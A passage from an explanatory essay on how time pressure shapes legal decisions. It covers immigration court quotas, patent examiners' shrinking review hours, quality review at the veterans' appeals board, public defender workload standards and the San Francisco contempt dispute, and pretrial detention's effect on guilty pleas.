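Meanwhile the number of judges fell and then recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026) estimates that 115 judges left in the 2025 fiscal year, the most since at least 2011, and that another 88 left in the following three months. The agency then hired heavily and finished the 2026 fiscal year with 753. Because there were well under 753 judges for much of that year, the average workload was higher than the 1,290 in the table, although temporary judges took some of it.

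*Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes how the courts reached this pace. In June 2026 they held more than 1,300 "mega" hearings, sessions in which one judge has more than 50 cases listed for short preliminary hearings. That was nearly three times as many as in June 2025. Many people had little more than a month's notice, down from about six months.

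On one such day in Harlingen, Texas, Judge Delia Gonzalez had about 90 cases, most lasting less than five minutes. She refused requests for more time, including one from a Colombian man who had filed over 1,500 pages and wanted to get more records from home. More than 20 people did not appear. The same day, a judge in Utah had 159 cases and ordered the removal of a dozen people who did not appear.

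The agency told the reporters that judges were adjusting their schedules while handling every case fairly, and that delay harms immigrants with valid claims. Andrew Arthur, of a think tank that favours stricter immigration rules, agreed that a system in which cases never end has no credibility. But he also worried that judges might burn out or deny somebody due process.

Immigration judges ordered removal or voluntary departure in 83.5% of the cases they completed in the 2026 fiscal year up to August, according to TRAC (2026), a group that publishes court data. Fear of dismissal, as well as speed, may have contributed to that rate. The administration had fired about 125 immigration judges, and those who spoke to reporters for NOTUS's *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* described colleagues who feared they would lose their jobs if they ruled for an immigrant.

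One of the fired judges, Emmett Soper, said that the same facts often support either a grant or a refusal. A frightened judge could therefore refuse more claims even with a whole day to decide each one. Nearly 90% of the judges hired between May and August had been lawyers for the immigration enforcement agency, the military or prosecutors' offices, and they may see such cases differently from the judges they replaced. The department said it was restoring integrity after four years of what it called a de facto amnesty.

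Speed and fear changed at the same time as notice got shorter and new staff arrived, so the national figures cannot be used to isolate the effect of time. Isolating it would require a setting where the time per case falls, the officials stay the same, and nobody chooses which cases each official gets.

### Patent examiners with half the time

An American patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious from what people already knew. The Patent Office allots hours to each application according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15%, presumably because the office expects better examiners to work faster. For an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 had 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 had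 23.4.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to measure the effect of review time. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012, to staff records for about 9,000 examiners.

Simply comparing senior with junior examiners would mislead, since the people who stay and win promotion may have been more generous from the start. So Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades. In simplified form, their regression is

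Granted = examiner + year + pay grade + experience + error

where "Granted" is 1 if the application succeeded and 0 if it failed. The examiner term absorbs each person's lasting tendency to grant or refuse, and the year term absorbs changes across the whole office. The pay-grade term then captures how far a person's grant rate moves on promotion. Some examiners spend one year at a grade and others spend several, which is how the regression can tell a promotion from another year of practice. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so a newly promoted examiner should not receive better ones.

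Grant rates rose with every promotion. Between grade 7 and grade 14, as the time per application roughly halved, they rose by 19 percentage points in the simplest regression. The rise was 11 points when the regression included experience, and 9 among the smaller group of examiners whose data covered grades 7 through 14. Even the lowest estimate is large relative to the office's overall grant rate of 68%. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had a grade-7 allotment.

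The grant rate jumped at each promotion and then drifted down afterwards. By their ninth year at grade 14, examiners granted about 7 percentage points less often than when they reached that grade. These declines suggest that examiners don't simply grow more lenient with age. They seem to get better at finding reasons to refuse, but each promotion leaves them less time to do so.

Weaker supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own work, so they might grant more because they are checked less. But grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which brought no such formal change. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors might informally relax their checks at every promotion. However, refusals for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents, fell more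 than other kinds, and an examiner who was merely slacking would have no special reason to cut back on the slowest kind. The examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they issued, which suggests that they searched less.

### The quality of the extra patents

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If junior examiners refuse too many applications, a senior examiner who grants more might be correcting that error. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average, and look for evidence of what the additional patents were worth.

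Renewal rates are the clearest sign of the difference in quality. Owners have to pay to keep a patent in force, and they let the worthless ones lapse. Patents from grade-14 examiners were 22 percentage points less likely than those from grade-7 examiners to be in force after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. The extra patents that higher-grade examiners grant lower the average, so those patents must be worse than the rest.

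The size of the eight-year drop is hard to explain, though. The study's estimates imply that grade-7 examiners would grant about 54 of every 100 applications and grade-14 examiners about 73, so roughly a quarter of the senior examiners' patents are ones that grade-7 examiners would not have granted. Even if none of those had been renewed, the average renewal rate could have fallen by only about 26 points. Either the remaining patents got worse as well, perhaps because hurried examiners let broader claims through, or the figure reflects something besides examiners' time. Renewal also tracks commercial value, not legal validity, so it is good evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size.

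A second study, Frakes and Wasserman's *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), comes closer to measuring whether patents are valid. It uses the exact date of each examiner's promotion and separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as how a patient takes the drug. After a promotion, the estimated chance that an examiner's secondary patents were valid fell by 10 percentage points, then returned to its earlier level within about a year.

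For active-ingredient patents, the study found no evidence that faster examiners were less accurate. These applications define the invention by its chemical structure, which examiners can search for efficiently, and the rules for judging them are clearer. A target that is harmless for simple cases may still lead to worse decisions in difficult ones, and an office-wide average would not show the difference.

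The drug study also examines a 2010 reform in which the Patent Office gave all examiners, whatever their grade, two more hours per application. The validity of secondary patents rose afterwards. The reform did not promote examiners or release them from supervision, so the rise supports the explanation that more time improves their decisions. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more time would cut the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points.

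### Which way a hurried decision falls

Examiners who are short of time grant more patents because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements. An examiner who cannot set out a reason to refuse in the time available must grant the patent.

In immigration court, the same shortage tends to hurt the person whose case is being decided. Someone who misses a hearing gets a removal order, and an asylum seeker has to prove the claim. If Judge Gonzalez's Colombian claimant needed the records he had no time to obtain, a faster schedule weakened his claim even though no one had judged it weak.

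Rules and software can set the default too. The default was refusal for Cigna's mismatched claims and approval at the Medicare contractor whose software was not ready. The Home Office expected to grant most of the older asylum claims it decided by questionnaire. Knowing which outcome an official reaches by doing no further work on a case helps predict a target's effect.

The patent effect will not be the same size in courts. Much of an examiner's work is searching, and an extra hour may turn up the document that defeats an application, whereas a judge may spend an extra hour on testimony that changes nothing. An examiner also hears only from the applicant, while a judge hears from two sides and can rely on their lawyers when time is short. That safeguard is weaker in immigration court, where the government always has a lawyer and many immigrants have none.

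The cuts also differed in scale. Examiners lost about half their time over a series of promotions. The quota of 700 was only slightly above the average the Justice Department gave for its judges, so a judge already completing 800 cases a year had no reason to change anything.

Even so, the patent studies support the premise that more time would have changed outcomes, at least for hard cases. The officials studied were experienced and had just earned promotions for good work. They had no risk score or AI summary to fall back on, but the legal presumption gave them a ready answer.

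### When accuracy becomes the target

One remedy is to reward accuracy as well as speed, as the 15% remand ceiling was meant to do. But a measure of quality can stop measuring quality once people have a stake in the result, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. People can improve the number by doing better work or by changing what gets counted, and changing the count is often easier.

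The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5 to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

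Because drafts were selected for review at random, the second aim could be tested. If the review caught mistakes that mattered, reviewed drafts should have fared better on appeal than the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. It found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and its estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely.

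They conclude from the Board's internal records that this failure was probably by design, because scoring well on "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. The Board's score was the share of decisions in which its own reviewers found no legal mistake, so each recorded error lowered the score and a narrow definition of error raised it. A team that looked for everything an appeals court might object to would have helped veterans but made the Board look worse.

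David Ames, one of the four researchers, had headed that review office. He said the Board was using some of its most talented attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that the Board decided 85,288 cases in 2018, 62% more than the year before, and still reported that 94% of its decisions were free of legal error. It also says that the Social Security Administration had asked its disability judges for almost 20% more decisions. An agency in that position needs to know whether quality is slipping, and it could not have learned this from a score like the Board's.

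Reducing reversals was one of the programme's own goals, and it made almost no progress on that goal in nearly 15 years. The reviewers may still have improved some decisions without changing the outcome on appeal, because an appeals court may send a case back over a point that a reasonable reviewer would not have called an error.

The Board kept checking random drafts each month. A later review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Board itself defined the types of error it looked for and had not fully assessed what caused the common ones. The Board also monitored what happened to its decisions in the appeals court, whose standards it does not set.

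A remand rate has the same advantage, because outsiders decide what counts as a mistake. But the 2018 performance plan for immigration judges did not specify whether the rate was a share of completed cases or of appeals. If a judge completes 700 cases, of which 70 are appealed and 20 are sent back, the remand rate is either 3% of completions, which is within the 15% limit, or 29% of appeals, which is in the failing range.

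On either basis, the rate doesn't count wrong decisions that nobody appeals. When a person without a lawyer doesn't appeal because they don't know the judge made a mistake, the case counts as a completion but not as a remand. A hurried judge who sees many such people can score well on both measures.

Remands also arrive late because the Board of Immigration Appeals has a large backlog. It had 219,945 appeals pending at the end of 2025. In the 2026 fiscal year it completed nearly 46,400, its highest total in 20 years, and at that rate the pending appeals alone would take more than four years. An immigration judge who completes 1,000 cases a year could therefore decide another 4,000 cases before learning of an error in an earlier one.

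## Public defenders' workloads

Caseload figures for American public defenders are maximums, unlike the quota for immigration judges, which set a minimum number of cases. A public defender is a lawyer whom the government pays to represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford to hire one. The number of clients depends on arrests and prosecutors' charging decisions, while the number of lawyers depends on a public budget, so an office can easily have too few lawyers for its clients. A workload standard can be used to measure the shortage.

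### The making of a workload standard

In 1973 the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals recommended that a defender take no more than 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanors a year. Felonies are the more serious crimes, usually those that carry more than a year in prison. A lawyer with both kinds could combine them in proportion, for example 75 felonies and 200 misdemeanors. The commission took the figures from a committee of the defenders' national association, without measuring anyone's work. Defender offices used these limits for decades, and under them a murder and a stolen credit card each count as one felony.

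Pace, Brink and colleagues (2023) sought to replace these limits in the *National Public Defense Workload Study*, published by the research institute RAND. They reviewed 17 state studies from 2005 to 2022, then asked a panel of 33 criminal defence lawyers how many hours, on average, a lawyer needs to represent a client reasonably effectively under the profession's norms. The panel gave an answer for each of 11 types of adult criminal case.

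The panel used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s for forecasting. Each expert first answers alone, which makes it harder for one senior or forceful member to sway the others. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

An average also has to include work that only some cases need. If a motion to exclude evidence takes eight hours and a quarter of cases need one, these motions add two hours to the average case.

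The table gives the panel's hours and the number of cases that would fill 2,080 hours, the study's working year.

| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Felony with possible life sentence without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Other murder | 248 | 8 |
| Serious sexual offence | 167 | 12 |
| Other high-level felony | 99 | 21 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
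| Serious drink- or drug-driving | 33 | 63 |
| Other drink- or drug-driving | 19 | 109 |
| High-level misdemeanor | 22.3 | 93 |
| Low-level misdemeanor | 13.8 | 150 |
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 | 154 |

The old felony limit of 150 has become the limit for the least serious misdemeanors. Real caseloads are mixed, so an office adds up the hours. A lawyer with 20 mid-level felonies has committed 1,140 hours and can take about 26 more low-level felonies.

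Even these limits favor the employer, because they are based on a lawyer spending 2,080 hours a year on cases, or 40 hours a week for all 52 weeks. A lawyer who takes four weeks off and spends two on training has 1,840 hours, enough for 52 low-level felonies instead of 59.

A lawyer who carries the full 1973 load of 150 felonies, all low-level, would need 5,250 hours at 35 hours each, or two and a half years' work. In a 2,080-hour year, the lawyer can give each client about 14 hours. If the felonies are mid-level, the load needs 8,550 hours, a year's work for about four lawyers. A defender with 400 low-level misdemeanors has just over five hours for each.

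### The work that goes first

A lawyer who is 21 hours short on every case cannot cut that time evenly across tasks. The judge schedules hearings, and everyone notices if the lawyer misses one. Work such as visiting the scene of the arrest is easier to drop, because nobody in the courtroom sees whether the lawyer has done it.

In *Public Defender v. State* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court described the effects of heavy workloads at the public defender's office in Miami-Dade County. Lawyers handling the lowest grade of felony might have 50 cases set for trial in a single week. They were routinely unable to interview clients, investigate, question witnesses before trial or advise properly on plea offers made at the first hearing. They gave priority to clients in custody and those facing the most serious charges. Other clients in effect had no lawyer for long periods between their first hearing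 and trial.

*The Missouri Project* (2014), a study by the accounting firm RubinBrown for the American Bar Association, shows the same pattern in Missouri. It compared defenders' timesheets with the time a Delphi panel thought their cases needed, excluding time in court. Lawyers spent 84.5 hours on a homicide, or 79% of the recommended 106.6, and 2.3 hours on a misdemeanor, or 20% of the recommended 11.7. The same lawyer may therefore truly advocate for one client and do little more than approve the outcome for the next.

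Digital evidence has made the time pressure worse. San Francisco's elected public defender, Mano Raju, told KQED that body cameras, surveillance systems and phones have created much more material to review in every case. If four officers attend a street fight and each camera records for an hour, watching all the footage once would take more than a quarter of the 14 hours, and the lawyer would still have to interview witnesses.

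Overloaded defenders are left mostly with appearing in court, passing on the prosecutor's offer and bargaining over it. This still takes skill, and an experienced defender who knows what a particular prosecutor usually accepts for a particular charge may get a decent offer after reading only the police report. But then nobody has used any other account of the facts, which is one way that overload contributes to guilty pleas.

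### Objections to the hours

The national panel consisted entirely of defence lawyers. Their profession gains if governments hire more of them, and a prosecutor, a judge or a county treasurer might have chosen lower numbers. The Delphi method can bring 33 people to agree, but if they all start with the same bias, the figure they agree on will still be biased.

The hours are also based on professional judgement. Nobody compared clients whose lawyers spent 35 hours with clients whose lawyers spent 25, so a county cannot use the study to work out what it would lose by paying for 25.

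Pace and colleagues have reasonable answers to part of this. Timesheets alone would not be enough, because they record what overloaded lawyers manage to do, and a standard based on them would treat the overload as normal. Prosecutors and judges see little of a defender's investigation or client meetings, so they are poorly placed to say how long these take. The panel also had professional standards to apply, along with the earlier state studies, so its members were not free to describe an ideal defence for an unlimited budget.

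These replies justify asking defence lawyers, but they do not show that 35 hours is the right figure for a low-level felony. Even if the true figure were half that, a lawyer with 150 such cases a year would need 2,625 hours, about 50 a week with no holidays, so 150 felonies would still be too many.

The more practical objection is cost. An office whose lawyers all carry 150 low-level felonies would need about two and a half times as many lawyers to meet the new limit. The American Bar Association and the accounting firm Moss Adams applied a similar method in *The Oregon Project* (2022) and found that Oregon had the equivalent of 592 full-time defenders and needed 1,888. A state could also close the gap by prosecuting fewer minor cases.

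### Whether more time changes verdicts and sentences

A cut in defenders' hours matters most if it changes what happens to their clients. Several studies compare lawyers who work under different conditions and receive their clients almost at random.

Philadelphia used to assign one in five murder defendants to its public defender association and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), Anderson and Heaton found that the association's clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and that their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. The appointed lawyers worked largely alone, for fees that gave them little reason to prepare. The association assigned teams and had its own investigators.

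These large effects on very serious cases suggest that preparation matters. But the two groups differed in pay, support and independence from the judge as well as in time. The salaried defenders also did well, so a public defender is not necessarily the weak option.

Agan, Freedman and Owens come closer to isolating effort in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (2021). In one large Texas jurisdiction, the same private lawyers represented both clients who hired them and poor defendants assigned to them by the court. The assigned clients generally did worse. Differences between the cases explained part of the gap. Another large part came from the same lawyer getting worse results for assigned clients, while worse lawyers taking more assigned work mattered less. A lawyer's ability is the same for both kinds of client, so effort is a plausible explanation, although clients who can pay a lawyer may also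 have other advantages that don't appear in court records.

*The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton, 2019) compared two defender organisations in the Bronx, one of which added social workers and civil lawyers to its criminal defence teams. Clients of that organisation were 16% less likely to go to jail or prison, and their expected sentences were 24% shorter, but they were convicted about as often. If extra hours have similar effects, a county that judges its defenders by acquittals would miss most of the benefit.

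None of these studies isolates the effect of caseload, as the patent research nearly did for examiners. Together they make it likely that better-resourced defence produces lighter sentences, at least in serious cases, but they cannot show how much a client gains when a lawyer's caseload falls from 150 felonies to 59.

However, a county that fills the gap quickly by doubling its staff with new graduates gives each client more hours from a less experienced lawyer. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) found that in Clark County, Nevada, where the defender's office assigned felony cases at random, a lawyer with ten years' experience obtained sentences 17% shorter on average than one in the first year.

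### Refusing cases in San Francisco

A public defender who thinks their caseload is too heavy can ask for more money, work faster or refuse clients. San Francisco's office began refusing new cases one day a week in May 2025, declaring itself unavailable. It turned down more than 250 felony cases that year, according to a court order reported by the Daily Journal. The court assigned them to private lawyers from a bar association panel that normally steps in when the public defender has an ethical conflict, such as two clients who blame each other.

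In January 2026 Judge Harry Dorfman of the city's Superior Court ordered Raju to stop declining cases. Raju kept declining some, and in March the judge held him in contempt and fined him $26,000, or $1,000 for each of 26 refusals. Raju wanted either funding to hire more lawyers or fewer cases from the district attorney. He told the Associated Press that everyone on his team could halve their workload and still have more than a full-time job.

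The judge concluded that the office had enough lawyers. *Judge Holds San Francisco Public Defender in Contempt of Court* (Kangarloo-Foroutan, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the office put its workload at 150%. That is hard to reconcile with Raju's remark, since a lawyer at 150% of a full load who gave up half of it would be at 75%. On appeal, the defence argues, among other things, that the judge collected too little information about caseloads before he ruled. An agreed workload standard would at least have given the two sides a common basis for calculating workloads.

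The fine has not taken effect because the state Court of Appeal has paused it twice, without deciding who was right. The court first paused it on 8 April but called the challenge premature and sent Raju back to the trial court, according to the Daily Journal's *Appeals court stays contempt sanction against San Francisco public defender* (2026). The trial court rejected his challenges. The appeal court paused the fine again on 10 April, the day the money was due, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026) announced.

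The appeal court heard the main arguments on 19 November 2026. Raju's lawyer, Kory DeClark, relied on a state law about providing other counsel when the public defender is unavailable. He said a court should start by deferring to a defender who reports having no capacity. Redmond (2026), whose article *Public defender has the right to refuse cases, Appeals Court is told* openly supports Raju, wrote that the three judges seemed doubtful about both sides. Justice Gordon Burns asked whether a court may explore why a lawyer is unavailable, and also how it can appoint one who isn't ready to proceed.

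A defender could refuse cases to bargain over the budget if no judge can review a claim of overload. But if a judge can simply override the claim, the client gets a lawyer who has already said that he cannot do the job. Ruskin (2026) reports in *SF Public Defender Mano Raju Hits Appeals Court* that defenders from 36 California counties have backed Raju and that the court should rule within 90 days of the hearing, so by mid-February 2027.

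Refusing cases protects the clients the office keeps but may harm the people it turns away. In *Make or Buy?* (2022), Shem-Tov used older San Francisco records to compare co-defendants, one with a public defender and another with an appointed private lawyer. The public defender's clients were 22% less likely to go to prison, and their prison terms were 10% shorter. The office may not have been as stretched then, so the gap could be smaller today. Redmond argues that outside lawyers also cost the city more than hiring enough defenders would.

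Private lawyers can also be in short supply. Oregon had so few defenders that some people were jailed without a lawyer. In *Betschart v. Oregon* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order to release most defendants whom the state had held for seven days without providing one.

### Washington's new limits

Washington State's Supreme Court, which makes the rules for lawyers, also sets the limits on public defenders' caseloads, so a defender there does not have to risk contempt to invoke them. In June 2025 the court ordered new maximums of 47 felonies or 120 misdemeanors a year for a full-time defender. The previous limits were 150 felonies and 300 or 400 misdemeanors, depending on how the local office counted cases.

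The new numbers follow closely from the national study. 47 low-level felonies at 35 hours each take 1,645 hours, and 120 low-level misdemeanors at 13.8 hours each take 1,656. The state bar association, which proposed the figures, had assumed about 1,650 hours a year for casework instead of 2,080. It also gave heavier cases more weight, counting a murder as seven low-level felonies, which is roughly the ratio of 248 hours to 35.

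The order took effect in January 2026 but gave local governments up to ten years to comply. Cities and counties pay for nearly all public defence in Washington, and many said that they could neither afford nor find the lawyers. The delay addresses that objection but leaves clients worse off in the meantime, because a defender could still handle well over 47 felony cases in 2030 without breaking the rule.

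### Software for the defence

Some offices try to reduce the hours a case needs, and the most obvious place to save time is in reviewing recorded evidence. JusticeText, a company that sells mainly to public defenders, transcribes footage from body cameras, police interviews and jail phone calls, and lets a lawyer search the text and cut clips for court. If a client says that he asked for a lawyer during questioning, his defender can search the transcript for "lawyer" and go straight to that moment. The request could matter a great deal, because police must stop questioning a suspect in custody who clearly asks for a lawyer.

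A transcript covers only what the microphone picked up and the software recognised, and people who shout over each other in the street are hard to transcribe. It also will not show that an officer reached into a pocket before the client agreed to a search. Searching transcripts works best when the lawyer already knows what to look for, usually from talking to the client.

Other tools work on documents. The Miami-Dade public defender, whose overload the Florida court described in 2013, was early to use CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on language models, for research and drafting. A defender can ask such a tool to summarise police reports, compare two witness statements or write a first draft of a motion. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) lets lawyers use these tools but leaves them responsible for the result. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool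 and the task. The opinion also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter.

AI drafting tools could help overloaded lawyers do some of the work they now drop. A lawyer who may never get to a motion that takes eight hours might write it if the software cut the time to two. The software cannot visit a witness, though, or persuade a frightened client to explain what happened.

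Suppose, generously, that a low-level felony needs ten hours of reviewing evidence and drafting, and that software cuts this to four. The case then needs 29 hours instead of 35, and a lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year can handle about 72. The lawyer with 150 cases would still have less than half the time they need.

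## Plea bargaining under time pressure and detention

American defence lawyers handle far more plea offers than trials, whether or not they are overloaded. In a plea bargain, the prosecutor offers a lesser charge or a shorter sentence, and in return the defendant pleads guilty and gives up the right to a trial. The lawyer passes on the offer and advises on it, the client decides, and a judge takes the plea at a hearing. A client who refuses can still have a trial, but the offer may expire or get worse.

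Federal courts imposed sentences in 66,662 cases in fiscal year 2025, and the defendant had pleaded guilty in 97.7% of them, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Trials accounted for 0.3% of the immigration cases and 25.2% of the murder cases. These figures exclude defendants who were acquitted or had their charges dropped. Among all federal defendants in 2018, about 90% pleaded guilty, 2% went to trial and 8% had their cases dismissed, according to Criminal Legal News' *American Bar Association's 2023 Plea Bargain Task Force Report*.

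State figures are less complete. GBH's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023) reports that an American Bar Association task force set up in 2019 found trial rates below 3% in Pennsylvania, Texas and New York. Santa Cruz County in Arizona held no criminal trials from 2010 to 2012.

### The trial penalty

The trial penalty is the gap between the sentence offered for a guilty plea and the sentence expected after conviction at trial. According to Reason's *Rampant Plea Bargaining Is a Raw Deal for Defendants*, the task force reported that federal felony sentences are on average seven years longer after a trial than after a plea.

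That average is a poor guide to what any one defendant risks, because the crimes that go to trial are different from the ones that end in pleas. In 2025 immigration offences, which usually bring short sentences, made up 38% of federal guilty pleas but only 5% of trials. Murder made up 0.5% of pleas and 6.5% of trials. This difference would make sentences after trial longer on average even if no judge ever lengthened a sentence because the defendant had refused to plead. Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025), in *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated*, make this criticism about most white-collar cases. A proper measurement would need records of the offers defendants turned down, which the task force wants courts and prosecutors to collect.

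The gap between the plea offer and the trial sentence also depends on the strength of the evidence. NDAA (2023), the national association of state and local prosecutors, says that the largest gaps often arise where the defendant has the most bargaining power, for example because a key witness has disappeared. A prosecutor who expects to win nine times out of ten has little reason to offer much less than the trial sentence, while one who expects to win one time in five may settle for a fifth of it. An innocent person with little evidence against them may therefore get an especially tempting offer. Criminal Legal News cites a study of people cleared by DNA evidence in which 11% had pleaded guilty.

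### The defendant's choice

Measured in months of jail, a guilty plea is the better option if

O + R < p × (S + R) + W

where O is the time in the offer, R is the harm of a criminal record, p is the chance of conviction at trial, S is the sentence after a trial and W is the cost of waiting for one.

In an invented example, a man is in jail on a minor charge. The prosecutor offers him a sentence of time already served if he pleads guilty, which would let him go home today. His trial is three months away, he has a 20% chance of conviction, and the sentence would be six months. He thinks a record would be as bad for him as three months in jail.

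| Cost in months | In jail | At liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading guilty: the record | 3 | 3 |
| Trial: risk of conviction, 0.2 × (6 + 3) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Trial: waiting | 2.4 | 0 |
| Trial: total | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The three-month wait adds only 2.4 months to his expected time in jail because courts normally deduct time served from the sentence. If the jury convicts him, he serves six months in total whether or not he was detained before trial. If it acquits him, which is 80% likely, he has spent three months in jail for nothing. The wait therefore adds the most expected jail time for the people least likely to be convicted.

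With these numbers, the defendant does better to plead guilty if he is in jail but to go to trial if he is at liberty, even though the evidence is the same. If a witness changes her story and his chance of conviction falls to 5%, going to trial from jail would still mean 3.3 months in custody on average, which is more than the plea. A jailed defendant should therefore take the offer however weak the evidence is, unless acquittal is certain, while a defendant at liberty should take it only if his chance of conviction is above one in three. Even weeks of investigation by his lawyer would change the jailed defendant's best choice only if she found something that made the prosecutor drop the case or improve the offer.

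The result depends on how bad the defendant thinks a criminal record is. If he thinks it is worse than four and a half months in jail, he should go to trial even if he is detained. If he thinks it is less bad than a month and a half in jail, he should plead guilty even if he is free. Detention changes his best choice only when his view falls between those two points. Real defendants don't weigh their options this neatly, and some innocent people will refuse to say that they committed a crime, whatever they are offered. Still, people who have faced this choice recognise the calculation. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) cites Euvrard and Leclerc's interviews with 23 people who had pleaded guilty, some of whom said that the jail time on offer could equal the time they would spend waiting for trial.

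### How a risk score can lead to a conviction

In the earlier Public Safety Assessment example, a 21-year-old was accused of stealing a car, and an open shoplifting charge raised his new-arrest score from 3 to 5. Nobody would use either score to decide whether he stole the car. But if a judge jails him partly because of the higher score, W increases, and he may plead guilty to the theft because of an unproven shoplifting charge.

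A felony conviction would add a point to his new-arrest total the next time the police arrest him. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) is about this kind of loop, in which decisions based on a person's criminal history also add to that history.

Scores can also help defendants. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made 30–40% more lenient bail decisions in marginal cases. A defendant released because of a low score can wait for trial at home, which reduces the pressure to plead guilty.

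### Evidence from randomly assigned bail judges

Jailed defendants plead guilty more often than released ones, but that alone doesn't show that detention causes guilty pleas, because judges tend to jail people with longer records and more serious charges. Researchers can get around this problem in courts where defendants come before bail judges more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others.

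Say that a strict judge jails 40 defendants in every 100 and a lenient one jails 30, and that 61 of the strict judge's defendants later plead guilty, compared with 60 of the lenient judge's. The two groups were alike before the bail hearing, so ten extra detentions produced one extra plea:

effect of detention = difference in plea rates ÷ difference in detention rates = 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percentage points

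This method measures the effect on borderline defendants, whom one judge would jail and another would release. A risk score is also most likely to matter for these defendants.

Three studies estimate the effects of pretrial detention by comparing defendants who went before stricter and more lenient bail judges. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) covers Philadelphia and Miami, with more than 420,000 defendants according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2018) uses Philadelphia alone, where the magistrates who set bail work five days on and five off, rotating through day and night shifts, so over time they all see the same mix of people. *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes* (Koppel, Bergin and colleagues,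 2022) covers New York City, where the share of defendants jailed ranged from 18% to 51% across 63 judges.

| Study | What counts as detention | Extra guilty pleas (percentage points) | Extra convictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbie and colleagues | More than three days | 10.8 | 14 |
| Stevenson | More than three days | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Koppel and colleagues | Any time after the first hearing | 23 | 24 |

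Stevenson's estimates are less than half as large as those of Dobbie and colleagues, although about three-quarters of their cases should be the same as hers. She attributes the difference to how the two studies measure magistrates' strictness. The Philadelphia magistrate who was most lenient overall was the strictest with people charged with robbery, so a single strictness figure for each magistrate can be misleading. Stevenson lets strictness vary with the crime and the defendant. When she uses one figure per magistrate, her estimate for guilty pleas rises to 12 points. Dobbie and colleagues think any bias from this source is small.

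All three studies find that detention increases guilty pleas. If a new risk tool led judges to jail 100 more borderline defendants, roughly 5 to 23 more of them would plead guilty. Even at the top of that range, most of the 100 would have made the same plea decision if they had been free.

It is harder to say how many of the extra pleas come from innocent people. Stevenson found that they came largely from defendants who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. But some guilty people escape conviction by frightening witnesses or delaying until they lose interest, which is harder to do from jail. Some of the extra convictions are therefore probably correct.

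Detention also raises convictions where plea bargaining is less common. Chile restricts the practice, yet *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes* (Dominguez and Lazcano, 2025) found that detention there raised the conviction rate from 53% to 76%, largely because more cases went to trial instead of ending in a settlement or suspended prosecution. Pressure to plead evidently explains only part of detention's effect. In 2016 Chile let prosecutors resolve robbery cases through plea procedures, and the effect of detention on robbery convictions grew by 29 percentage points, while other crimes showed no similar change. The same law increased robbery sentences and limited the alternatives to trial, so Dominguez and Lazcano could not isolate the effect of the plea procedures.

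New York State's restrictions on bail, which took effect in 2020, might have provided another test, but the pandemic disrupted the courts in the same period. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2023) found that in cases covered by the restrictions, the share of misdemeanor convictions leading to jail fell from 11% in 2018 to 6% in 2021. The researchers do not claim that the reform caused the drop.

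### What a lawyer can add before the offer expires

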